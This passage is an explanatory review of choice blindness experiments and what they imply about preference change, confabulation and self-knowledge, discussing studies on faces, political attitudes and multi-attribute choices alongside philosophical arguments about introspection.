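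The gap between 82.5% and 43.8% probably exaggerates how much reporting a swap helps preserve a preference. People who strongly prefer one face may be more likely to notice the swap, and would be more likely to choose that face again anyway. Comparing all swapped pairs with all ordinary ones avoids this problem because the researchers chose the swapped pairs at random.

### The flaw in the free-choice experiments

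Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. Their evidence came from the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down.

The economist Keith Chen showed that the gap between a person's ratings of two options can widen after a choice even if choosing doesn't change how much they like either one. Suppose a woman's real liking for two paintings is 7 and 5, but her ratings vary a little and she first gives both a 6. She then chooses the painting she really likes more. When she rates them again, her answers will probably be closer to 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings has grown from zero to about two points, though her liking for the paintings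 hasn't changed.

In symbols, each rating is the person's real liking u plus a random error. If the two first ratings are equal and the person chooses painting A over painting B, the expected gap between the second ratings is

E(u_A − u_B, given equal first ratings and a choice of A)

This is above zero whenever choices depend on liking at all, because the choice sorts people by a preference they already had, and the second rating then reflects that preference.

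Chen and Jane Risen tested this in 2010 by moving the choice to the end. People rated paintings twice and then chose between two of them. They still rated the painting they later chose higher the second time, and the choice could not have caused the increase because they had not made it yet.

A swap avoids the artefact because the experimenter, not the participant's taste, determines which face the participant seems to have chosen. Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this by ignoring what people had really chosen and comparing pairs where the participant received the left-hand face with pairs where the participant received the right-hand one. Because the swaps were random, an existing preference could not have produced a difference between these groups. Yet in the second round, people tended to choose whichever face they had received. In the final ratings, the left-hand face was 0.9 points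 ahead when people had received it and 0.1 points behind when they had received the right-hand face.

Other researchers solved the problem with "blind" choices. In a 2010 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people chose between two holiday destinations whose names they believed were flashing up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed only nonsense symbols. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, explains that such a choice cannot reveal an existing preference, so it cannot create the artefact. People still raised their rating of the destination they had supposedly picked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* adds that this happened when they thought the choice was their own, but not when they thought a computer had made it.

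The effect of blind choices is fairly small, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation across four studies designed to meet Chen and Risen's criticism. The final ratings in the swap experiment differed by almost three times as much, even though those participants had seen and compared two faces before picking one.

### Looking longer, or rating first

A person who explains a swapped choice also spends several extra seconds looking at the face they rejected, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new participants. Half did the card trick without the attractiveness ratings. The experimenter openly handed each of the others either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and asked them to look at it for ten seconds.

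After the card trick, people repeated their choice in 83.3% of ordinary pairs and 61.6% of swapped ones, a drop of about 22 percentage points. When people only held and looked at a face, they repeated their choice in 88.3% of cases if it was the face they had chosen and 78.3% if it was the one they had rejected. The researchers conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism, because this ten-point drop was not statistically reliable and people who had only looked at the rejected face were more consistent than those who had received it in a swap. But the second comparison only just reached significance, and a real drop of ten points would account for nearly half the effect. Exposure alone probably doesn't explain the effect, but it may contribute.

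*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study from Singapore, raised a different objection. In the first Lund experiment, people always rated the supposedly chosen face before the other one. Someone who wanted to finish quickly could give the first face the higher score each time, and might then repeat those scores at the end. This does not explain the second Lund experiment, where people changed their choices without rating any faces.

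### How long the change lasts

In the Singapore study, people rated each face separately, on average about six minutes after choosing. The 25 who took part in the follow-up rated the faces again online about two weeks later. As a baseline, the researchers included pairs where people made a choice but never explained it. The table shows how much higher, on average, people rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

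| | Minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for the face they had chosen, and explaining a swapped one weakened it. After a swap, people still rated the originally chosen face higher on average. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of unswapped pairs, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

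Two weeks later, the lead was almost the same for all three kinds of pair. For swapped pairs it had recovered from 0.38 to 0.55, so the swap seems to have temporarily hidden the original preference rather than replaced it. The effects of blind choices may last longer, since a follow-up by Sharot and colleagues found some changes up to three years later. This is possibly because people in those studies began with no real preference between the two destinations, so they had none to return to.

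The Singapore study also checked whether the change depended on reporting the swap. Among the 12 people who had caught at least one swap, the originally chosen face led by 0.52 after reported swaps and 0.22 after unreported ones. The difference is in the same direction as in Lund, but with only 60 trials it could easily be due to chance.

### What people remember choosing

If a swap works by giving people a false belief about what they chose, they should misremember the choice later. In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) had 37 students choose one face from each of 36 pairs on a computer, and swapped the chosen face in eight of them. After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students saw one face from each pair beside a similar new face. They picked the one they recognised and said whether they had originally chosen it.

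Participants recognised the face they had seen earlier about equally well whether they had reported the swap (92.5%) or not (89.1%). They were much worse at remembering whether they had chosen it, answering correctly for 78.1% of ordinary pairs and 72.6% of reported swaps, but only 43.6% of unreported swaps. Pärnamets and colleagues point out that guessing would have given 50%. With about 110 unreported swaps, the true figure could be 50%, but it is clearly lower than for ordinary pairs. When participants were wrong, they more often remembered a rejected face as chosen than the reverse.

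This result is some of the better evidence that unreported face swaps mislead people, since anyone who had silently noticed a swap should have remembered which face they picked. It is not conclusive, because people who noticed a swap but came to prefer the new face had no way to say so, as in the online experiment by Marchant and colleagues. Others may have thought the later question was about the choice the computer had recorded.

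Other findings on memory are mixed. Pärnamets and colleagues cite one study in which people later recalled their numerical ratings of faces accurately despite false feedback. But in the 2013 study of rule-breaking, people who had not noticed that their answers were altered later repeated the altered answers.

### Altered answers before a Swedish election

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested political preferences, which matter more to most people than which of two strangers looks nicer. They ran the study during the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, when a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were in a close race. They recruited 162 people in Malmö and Lund and kept 160 in the analysis.

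Participants first marked how they intended to vote on a 100-millimetre line that ran from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, with "undecided" in the middle. They then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol tax. Meanwhile, for 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a blank copy of the same sheet with answers that favoured the other side. When the participant handed back the survey, the experimenter stuck the false answers over the real ones.

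The experimenter had altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked participants to explain about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of these, always saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Then the experimenter laid a coloured template over the sheet, and the two of them counted the answers favouring each coalition. For 92% of participants the total contradicted their voting intention (or, for undecided people, their real answers), and all of them accepted it as their own.

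When participants who had seen a false total marked the line again, their marks moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the coalition it favoured. In the control group, where people discussed and added up their real answers, the marks moved 1.7 millimetres. The more lopsided the false total, the further the marks tended to move.

Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, whereas opinion polls had put about 10% of voters between the coalitions. The 48% is made up as follows, with rounding:

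| Before and after the altered survey | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| From one coalition to the other | 10% |
| From one coalition to undecided | 19% |
| From undecided to one coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both times | 12% |

The comparison with the polls therefore overstates the swap's effect. About 18% of participants were undecided before anyone altered their answers, and two-thirds of them were still undecided at the end. The better measure is the 29% who gave up a definite side, though most of them moved only to the middle.

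The total also gave people what looked like new information. A voter who counts nine answers out of 12 for the other coalition has a sensible reason to reconsider, provided the answers are real. So the shift in voting intention may show that people took their supposed policy opinions seriously, and it does not show that they had no settled views. The researchers measured the shift within minutes and did not check how people later voted.

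### What explaining adds

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) examined whether altering people's answers changes their opinions on the same issues, rather than their voting intention, and for how long. The first of its two experiments had 140 participants. According to a summary on the learning website 1cademy, *False Beliefs and Confabulation’s Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes*, people rated political statements and then saw some of their answers again, half of them altered. One group only had to acknowledge each answer, while the other also had to argue for it. Everyone then answered the questions again, and once more a week later.

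According to 1cademy's summary (2021), participants accepted about half the altered answers, and their opinions shifted towards the false answers and remained shifted a week later. The change was larger among those who had given reasons. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also describes confabulatory reasoning as an important part of how the attitudes changed.

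People who have to argue for an answer also read it more carefully and think about it for longer, so the extra change may not come from the arguments themselves. If the arguments did cause it, longer explanations might lead to more change, but the size of the change was unrelated to the length of the explanation. This is only weak evidence that the arguments weren't the cause, because one good reason can persuade better than several poor ones.

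A change in one answer does not always spread to related judgements. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience, six weeks before the 2016 presidential election. For 69 of the 122 people in the final sample, the experimenters moved most of the answers towards the middle. Participants corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed. When they saw that most of their answers now fell in a category labelled "open-minded", 94% justified this result, similar to the 90% of the control group who justified their real results.

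Participants who had accepted the label "open-minded" still rated the two candidates as far apart in leadership competence as the control group did. This may be partly because few people would deny being open-minded, and agreeing that they are doesn't commit them to any view of either candidate. In a second experiment, 498 people took the survey online, and Clinton and Trump supporters accepted and justified the altered answers at nearly identical rates.

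In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to religion, using choice blindness to alter beliefs and attitudes in three studies. They argue that it avoids demand characteristics, the cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. That advantage depends on participants not noticing the altered answers. The Tübingen experiments suggest that some participants notice and keep quiet, and they may also go along with the false answer when the question comes up again.

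### No change of vote in Argentina

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish study before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, between Daniel Scioli and Mauricio Macri. Trained magicians questioned 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they were asked about. The experimenters again added up the answers so that the total put each person on the side opposite to their original answers. No one who initially supported either candidate changed their voting intention.

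In Sweden, 10% had switched sides. If the true rate in Argentina were the same, the chance that none of 50 people would switch would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Since the Swedish figure comes from only 113 people, the true rate could be as low as 6%, which would raise that chance to about 5%. The street result could therefore be due to chance, but that is unlikely.

A much larger web version also found no effect. Of the people who saw altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group, and the difference was not reliable. With more than 3,000 participants, an effect as large as the Swedish one would have been obvious. But this version was a weaker test, because it altered only two answers, moved them just past the midpoint, and never asked people to argue for them. Participants were also told that a complex algorithm had matched them with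 the other candidate, instead of having their answers counted up.

Several differences could explain why the street experiment failed as well:

- Argentines were choosing between two men in a bitterly divided contest. Afterwards, some said that they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it.
- The Swedish statements came from the coalitions' own programmes. The Argentine researchers had no detailed programmes to use, so they chose statements that divided supporters and critics of the outgoing president. Some participants dismissed them as beside the point.
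- The Swedes marked a line, which can record a small loss of certainty. The Argentine result counts only changes in whom people meant to vote for.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. The countries may also differ only in degree, because about half of the Swedes who resisted the false total gave similar reasons, citing their ideology or past votes. On learning the truth, one was relieved to be "not a social democrat after all."

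The web experiment also suggests that people can accept an altered answer with some doubt. Participants rated their confidence in each answer before saying whether they wanted to change it. Among the 816 people who asked to change neither altered answer, 60% were less confident in both of them than in either of the two real answers. If altering an answer had no effect on confidence, this would happen in about one case in six. The mildness of the altered answers does not fully explain the drop, because average confidence was 74.2 out of 100 for unreported alterations and 80.4 for real answers of similar strength. This doubt might limit how much an accepted answer influences a vote, but Rieznik and colleagues did not test whether more doubtful participants were harder to sway.

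### Why preferences might change

Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967. According to Bem, people learn about their own attitudes partly from what they do, as an observer would. A woman who believes she picked a photograph infers that she must like the face.

A more radical view is that people often have no stored preference and construct one when asked. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe research that supports this. When people thought about the digits of their social security number before valuing a bottle of wine, the digits influenced how much they would pay. In a survey, 61.5% of people picked preparing their children for life as the most important thing to them when it appeared on a list, but only 4.6% said anything similar when they had to answer in their own words. On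 this view, the choice people believe they made is one more cue they use to work out an answer.

The change might instead come from the explanations people give. Someone who has to defend a lower petrol tax thinks of arguments for it, perhaps for the first time, and may find them convincing. In PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018), Strandberg similarly says that choice blindness lets people "unleash their own powers of argumentation".

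These accounts can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| | If people give no reasons | If people know the answer is not theirs | How long the change should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Preferences change | No change | While people believe they made the choice |
| Constructed preferences | They change if the supposed choice comes to mind | Depends on what other cues are present | While the same cues are present |
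| New arguments | Little or no change | They change | While people remember and accept the arguments |

The results from blind choices fit self-perception theory well. People had no reasons to give, and they liked the destination more only if they believed they had picked it themselves. Participants also gave no explanations in a gambling experiment described in the 2011 chapter by Johansson and colleagues. They chose between, for example, a 45% risk of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. They then saw their choices again, some of them reversed, and only had to confirm or reject each one and say how satisfied they were. Few people noticed the reversals, and participants' later choices shifted toward the false ones.

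Arguing for an answer also seems to change attitudes. People who argued for their altered political answers changed more, and a grant report for the Bial Foundation describes an experiment that compared choice blindness with a version without deception. Both changed people's beliefs, and the researchers found no large difference between them. Self-perception cannot explain a change in people who know that the answer is not their own. The report proposes two separate mechanisms, one that depends on believing the answer is yours and one that comes from explaining an answer, regardless of whose it is. This fits the evidence better than either mechanism alone, though finding no large difference does not prove that the two versions work equally well.

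The idea that people construct their preferences is harder to test, because a person who judges the same two faces afresh each time, by the same standards, will usually reach the same verdict without having stored it. Construction could therefore also explain the 93.3% consistency in ordinary pairs and the recovery after two weeks in Singapore, which both look like signs of stored preferences. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance which cues people will use and how much weight they will give them.

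Another possible explanation is cognitive dissonance theory, in which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Johansson and colleagues concede that its predictions are almost identical to those of self-perception theory. They preferred self-perception mainly because early recordings showed no pupil widening on unreported swaps, and so no sign of inner conflict. Later recordings from Lund and Tübingen did show wider pupils on unreported swaps, which removes their main reason for setting dissonance aside.

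## What the findings imply about knowledge of one's own reasons

According to self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by watching what they do. Some philosophers and psychologists similarly argue that people explain a choice by working out a plausible reason for it, much as a stranger would, instead of remembering what moved them. Choice blindness seems to support this, because participants explain choices they never made. But getting from that finding to a general doubt about self-knowledge requires several assumptions, some much weaker than others.

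### The sceptical argument in steps

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm, but they did not argue for it in detail. A full argument would go like this:

1. After an accepted swap, the reasons people give cannot describe what caused their original choice.
2. These explanations look like the ones people give for choices they really made.
3. So the same process produces both.
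4. A process that supplies reasons for a choice nobody made is not direct access to the causes of choices.
5. So people do not have direct access to the causes of their ordinary choices either.

After a swap, only some people gave a reason that could not have led to their original choice. The person who mentioned the earrings did, because only the substituted face had them. Other remarks fitted both faces or only the original one, and some people may have noticed the swap and made something up. One clear case is enough to show that people sometimes confabulate about their choices, but a conclusion about explanations in general needs many more.

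The evidence that the two kinds of explanation look alike is also limited, since it comes mostly from short answers and from measures that could miss moderate differences. But even if nobody could tell them apart and one process produced both, that process could still be reliable. Suppose someone secretly puts a woman's watch forward by an hour. When a colleague asks her the time, she looks at her wrist and gives the wrong answer, in her usual words and with her usual confidence. She reads the time the same way on other days, when her answer is right. Similarly, people might explain a choice by combining what they remember of the decision with the photograph in front of them. This could work well as long as the photograph is the one they chose, as it almost always is outside a laboratory.

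A sceptic can fairly answer that reading a watch is not direct access to the time. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, distinguishes two arguments from confabulation to scepticism, which have different conclusions. The first is that the mistakes suggest people's accounts of their own minds are less reliable than we might think. The second is that the best explanation of the mistakes is that people know their own minds in basically the same way as they know other people's. The watch example answers the first argument, because a process can fail when someone tampers with it and be reliable otherwise, but it does not answer the second, because people might infer their reasons and usually infer them correctly.

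The argument also relies on a hasty inference from how people answered to what they could have known. A participant might have been able to remember the decision but described the card instead because that was easier.

The argument looks even weaker once we separate the four things a participant might know about a choice: which option they chose, what caused the choice, what they think justifies it, and what they now prefer. The sceptics are mainly interested in the cause, but a swap most directly tests whether people remember which option they chose. Accepting a swap shows little about what they now prefer and nothing about what they think justifies the choice. A man who has forgotten which of two houses he bought can't be expected to explain correctly why he bought it, but his forgetting wouldn't show that he didn't know his reasons when he signed the contract.

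### Interpreting oneself from evidence

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a detailed theory of how people could know their own minds without introspecting their thoughts. According to his interpretive sensory-access theory, people have direct access only to sensory information, including what they see and hear, their inner speech and their mental images. They have to work out their own judgements, intentions and decisions by interpreting this evidence, using the same ability they use to interpret other people. In a 2011 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, Carruthers says the two kinds of knowledge differ only because people have some evidence about themselves that nobody else has, such as their own inner speech.

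A possible defence of introspection is that it resembles sight. Seeing a table involves a great deal of unconscious processing, yet many philosophers say that people see the table directly. These philosophers are describing the viewer's experience and leave the brain processes to scientists. Carruthers replies that this defence fails for self-knowledge, because the traditional view holds that people know their own thoughts in a very different way from how they know other people's. If the same interpretive process lies behind both, that claim is wrong.

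Carruthers also draws on experiments with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga could show such a patient an instruction that reached only the right half, which usually cannot speak. In a well-known case, the instruction was to walk. The patient got up, and when the experimenter asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke. The half of his brain that controlled speech had never received the instruction, so it had apparently made up an intention to fit what his body was doing.

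As the philosopher Peters explains the argument, the patient did not know that he had confabulated this intention, and for all we know, other people may also only have the impression that they introspect their intentions. Carruthers concludes that this impression should not influence how we judge competing theories of self-knowledge. His conclusion removes only one reason for believing in introspection. To show that people do not introspect, he needs further arguments, such as the fit between his theory and other work in cognitive science.

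Choice blindness gives some support to the theory that people interpret themselves from evidence. If the theory is right, misleading evidence should mislead them, and the wrong photograph sometimes does. The participants' healthy, connected brains strengthen this support. But unlike in split-brain patients, nothing kept the original decision from the part of the brain that later had to explain it. Someone who believes in introspection can therefore say that participants knew their reasons as they chose, forgot them, and then relied on the photograph. Both theories predict that participants will sometimes cite a feature found only in the wrong photograph, such as earrings. Choice blindness does count against the idea that people can always tell whether they are remembering a reason or inferring one.

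### Whether there are any reasons to find

Nick Chater, a psychologist who has worked with the Lund group on preference change, takes a more radical view. In his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that introspection fails because people have no store of beliefs, motives and reasons beneath their passing thoughts. In his view, they improvise reasons when they need them, and stay fairly consistent because they draw on memories of what they thought and did before. Chater thinks our motives are no deeper than those of a character in a novel. A reader may wonder what Anna Karenina really wanted when she threw herself under the train, but there is no truth about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote.

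Johansson makes a related argument in his thesis, that choice blindness is a problem for theories that treat beliefs, desires and intentions as entities in the brain. He prefers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which beliefs and desires are tools that people use to predict and make sense of themselves and others.

On Chater's view, people can explain choosing either face because they improvise an explanation in both cases. But a person with a stored reason who had forgotten the face could say exactly the same thing. Some findings also suggest that the original choice leaves a trace. Some remarks fit only the original face, and preferences in the Singapore study recovered within two weeks. Chater could attribute these findings to memories of earlier thoughts, so they do not refute him, but they show that people do not start from nothing each time.

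Even if Chater is right that people have no stored reasons, their choices still have causes. A woman with no settled opinion about smiles may still pick a photograph because the person in it is smiling. If she later says she chose it for the hair, she is wrong about what caused her choice. Whether people can report such causes is therefore a separate question from whether they store reasons in advance.

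### When people cannot tell which reasons are wrong

The philosopher Robin Scaife argued in 2014 that confabulation threatens self-knowledge whichever theory of introspection is correct. He argues that people have grounds to doubt all their insights into how they made their decisions, because they cannot tell their confabulations apart from their accurate explanations. He thinks this holds even if confabulation is fairly rare and most explanations are accurate, as defenders of introspection often say.

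Choice blindness supports his premise. Raters judged that speakers sounded about as certain when explaining swapped choices as when explaining real ones, so a speaker's confidence did not help identify confabulation. But his conclusion also depends on how common confabulation is. People who cannot tell when they are confabulating have good reason to doubt their explanations if they confabulate often, but little reason if they rarely do.

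The point can be put as a formula. Let c be the share of explanations that are confabulated, a the chance that any other explanation is right, and r the chance that a confabulated one happens to be right. Then

P(explanation is right) = (1 − c)a + cr

Suppose that a is 0.9 and r is 0.3. If people confabulate one explanation in ten (c = 0.1), an explanation has an 84% chance of being right. If they confabulate nine in ten, the chance falls to 36%. These numbers are illustrative, and choice blindness experiments cannot replace them with real ones. The experimenters create the conditions for confabulation by swapping the photographs, so the number of confabulated answers they collect does not show how often people confabulate elsewhere. Scaife adds that a rich source of evidence for confabulation is often overlooked, which would raise c if he is right. Until someone can estimate c for everyday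 choices, his argument justifies some doubt about any given explanation but does not show how much.

### Making up one's mind

Some philosophers think this debate rests on a misunderstanding of what people do when they state their reasons. Richard Moran made an influential case for this in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He starts from the claim that people who want to know whether they believe something usually think about the subject, not about themselves. If a friend asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky. You settle what you believe by deciding that it will rain, and you take responsibility for that belief.

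Moran says that people have special authority when they declare a belief because it is up to them what they think, not because they are like expert witnesses testifying about facts in their own minds. This suggests that a participant who explains a choice of photograph by saying "I chose her because she is radiant" may partly be deciding that the woman is worth choosing. An observer could not decide this for the participant, however much the observer knew about the causes of the choice.

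Moran never claimed that people always know best about causes, so choice blindness cannot refute him by showing that they are wrong about them. The experiments on preference change even fit his idea quite well, since people who argued for an answer they had not given sometimes came to agree with it. But the experimenter decided which answer they would defend. If people make up their minds by weighing reasons, a swapped card can determine without their knowledge which reasons they weigh, which makes their authority over what they think less impressive than it first appears.

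Strijbos and de Bruin's *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) raises a similar objection. In its example, someone concludes after honest reflection that time with their children matters more than promotion at work, but keeps working late. Each time their partner complains, they repeat the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion. Eventually the partner stops listening and wants them to find out what keeps them at the office and do something about it. Moran regards such techniques as manipulating oneself from the outside. Strijbos and de Bruin think he counts too much as manipulation. They argue that a person who goes jogging to clear their head, or calls a friend to feel better, has a good reason for doing so and is still taking responsibility for their mind.

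Strijbos and de Bruin propose that when people attribute a belief or preference to themselves, they also shape their future behaviour. They call this mindshaping, in contrast to mindreading, which is trying to work out what is already in a mind. A parent who tells a child "you don't really want to hit your brother" may be describing the child's wishes, but is mainly teaching the child how to behave. Adults do something similar to themselves. Someone who says "I care about my health" gives other people a standard to hold them to, and whether the statement is a good one depends partly on whether they live up to it.

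In *Self-know-how and the Gap between Saying and Doing* (2019), which introduces a later paper on the same theme, de Bruin and Strijbos argue that people keep their authority by closing the gap between what they say about themselves and what they do, either by changing their behaviour or by taking back the claim. People who regularly do neither lose that authority.

The Lund experiment in which people chose between the same faces twice allows a rough test of this idea. When people had explained a swapped choice without reporting the swap, they later picked the face they had justified only about as often as chance would predict, so they hardly acted on the reasons they had given. They repeated their real choices far more often, but part of that consistency presumably came from a preference they had before they gave any reasons, so it does not show how much their explanations committed them.

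Living up to a stated reason also cannot change why a choice happened. If the man with the photograph looks for women with earrings from now on, his remark will become a good guide to his taste, but earrings will still not be why he pointed at the first woman. Strijbos and de Bruin accept that their account only partly protects people's authority. It covers what people now prefer and stand by, but does not answer the sceptic's doubts about what caused their choices.

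### Why people give a reason instead of saying "I don't know"

Most participants who missed a swap could have said they had no idea why they chose the face. Almost any explanation of their answers has to consider what they gained by giving a reason. Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, points out in *Confabulatory explanations* that a confident answer has social advantages over "I don't know". It makes people look like coherent thinkers and decision-makers, to themselves as well as to others. Confabulation may also shield patients with brain damage from an unwelcome truth, such as that a limb is paralysed.

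Besides these practical benefits, Bortolotti considered whether confabulation could help people gain knowledge. In *Authoring choices and constructing the self*, an early post, she admitted that she had very little to say about this. She has since argued that it can, because people who see themselves as competent and largely coherent have a better sense of themselves as agents, and because an explanation gives others something to question. She accepts the drawback that one badly founded explanation often leads to other badly founded beliefs.

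Bortolotti's argument depends on there being no better answer available. Her examples include the influence of position on shoppers, which people learn about by studying psychology, not by introspection. A shopper who praises the knit of her stockings is also right that she prefers that pair, and wrong only about why. In the face experiments, by contrast, someone who misses a swap is wrong about which face they chose, and the experiments with colour photographs suggest that some people had a better answer in memory and didn't give it. In the altered political surveys, people who argued for answers they had never given moved towards those answers, which is an example of the drawback she describes. The benefits may still be real, but choice blindness supports her argument less well than the stockings do.

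Keeling proposes a different motive. She thinks people feel a rational obligation to know why they hold their attitudes and to explain them by citing their reasons, and that they confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. This would explain why a participant feels awkward about having no reason for liking a face but would happily admit to not knowing why a tune is stuck in their head. Keeling takes this as evidence that people have a distinctive kind of access to why they hold their attitudes, which is the opposite of what is usually concluded. Choice blindness is compatible with her account but does little to test it, because the experimenter has asked for a reason and a participant might answer out of politeness.

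### Doubts about unconscious influence

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks attack scepticism from another side, by questioning the experiments behind it. In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences on decision-making, they concluded that much of the famous evidence is weak. One of their main complaints is that researchers measure awareness badly and then report that people were unaware. They set out four standards for a good measure, and the usual choice blindness procedure meets them unevenly:

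- **Reliability.** The measure should not depend on things like social pressure. Reports of swaps do, since students objected more often when a researcher seemed incompetent.
- **Relevance.** It should concern the information that actually matters to the decision. Asking whether someone noticed a swap tests their memory of the outcome, not their awareness of what caused the choice.
- **Immediacy.** It should come as soon as possible after the decision. The card trick does well here, because people answer within seconds.
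- **Sensitivity.** It should give people the best chance to show what they know. Waiting for them to object does not.

Newell and Shanks also reinterpret the stocking study, much as *Telling Just What We Know* does. They suggest that the shoppers judged each pair on its quality, and that position affected only how the comparison turned out.

Newell and Shanks's criticism weakens the choice blindness findings less than it might seem to. A swap can show that a stated reason did not cause the choice, but it does not reveal an unconscious influence that the person failed to report. Someone could therefore accept everything Newell and Shanks say and still believe that the remark about the earrings was a confabulation. For the same reason, choice blindness cannot replace the evidence they criticise, and a sceptic who wants to show that unconscious factors drive most choices will need other experiments.

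### Guided recall of a choice

People in the Lund experiments may have been able to remember their choices but had no reason to try. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tested this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013) by repeating the card trick with 30 management and engineering students in France. They used the photographs from the second Lund card experiment and let the students take as long as they liked to choose.

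Each student was to receive three swaps, but the experiment ended early for anyone who objected to one. After two of the swaps, the experimenter told the student to look carefully at the picture and say why they had chosen it. After the other swap, the experimenter handed the card back face down and began an interview that lasted between 17 and 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to return in their mind to the moment of the choice and see the two faces again, then asked about the decision in detail, including what the student had looked at first and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why the student had made the choice, and tried not to suggest anything about the faces. The student turned the card over only at the end.

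The main analysis counted 25 swaps with an interview and 48 without, although other parts of the paper give slightly lower totals.

| | With the interview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the card | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Clearly identified the picture as soon as the trick came up at the end | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Identified it later or with less certainty | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Did not detect the swap | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

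Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one, even though the face had been out of sight for at least 17 minutes in the interview trials and only about two seconds in the others. They had also taken less time to choose in the interview trials, 2.9 seconds on average compared with 3.5 seconds.

The 80% detection rate needs some caution, because 12 of the 20 detections came only in the questioning at the end. Students who had just heard about the trick could have guessed that it involved the picture they had discussed for half an hour. When asked which pictures they suspected, one student replied, "This was when you asked me a lot of questions." The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this did not bias the results, because the transcripts show no hints about the faces. But an interviewer who hopes a student will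 notice something can make that student more willing to speak up, even without giving hints.

The objections students made on the spot are better evidence, and they were still three times as common after an interview. It is unclear which part of the interview helped. The card lay face down throughout, so students could not build an explanation from the wrong face, as people holding the card can. Asking students for a short, unguided explanation with the card face down would show whether the elaborate questioning was necessary.

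The experiment is good evidence that some people who would have accepted a swap still have a usable memory of the face they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues go further and argue that the students' accounts of their decisions were reliable. These accounts were detailed, averaging 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations. Some students said they had imagined greeting the woman, and others that they had mentally laid one face over the other like tracing paper. But a person can remember a face well and still be wrong about how they compared it with another. The researchers suggest checking part of this by recording people's eye movements, to see whether someone who reports looking at the left-hand face first really did.

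### Knowing what mattered in a choice

To find out whether people know what caused their choices, researchers need an independent measure of the causes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained one by having people make the same kind of choice 100 times. The final samples across five studies totaled 1,144 people in the United States. In the first two studies, people chose between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. In the third, they chose between real films using ratings of attributes such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

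The standard model of such choices assumes that people give each attribute a weight and add up the results:

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person. Many people instead use shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, weighting all the attributes they care about equally, or considering only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues used a computer model to find the weights and shortcuts that best fitted each person's choices. Only 40% of people followed the standard model. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people look more ignorant of how they chose than they were.

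After the last choice, people reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used each shortcut. Observers in another group each saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the same things. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the weights from the model. The observers' figures are calculated from the differences that Morris and colleagues give.

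| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, people who chose | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Without those who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Average correlation, observers | about .63 | – | about .32 |
| Described all their shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

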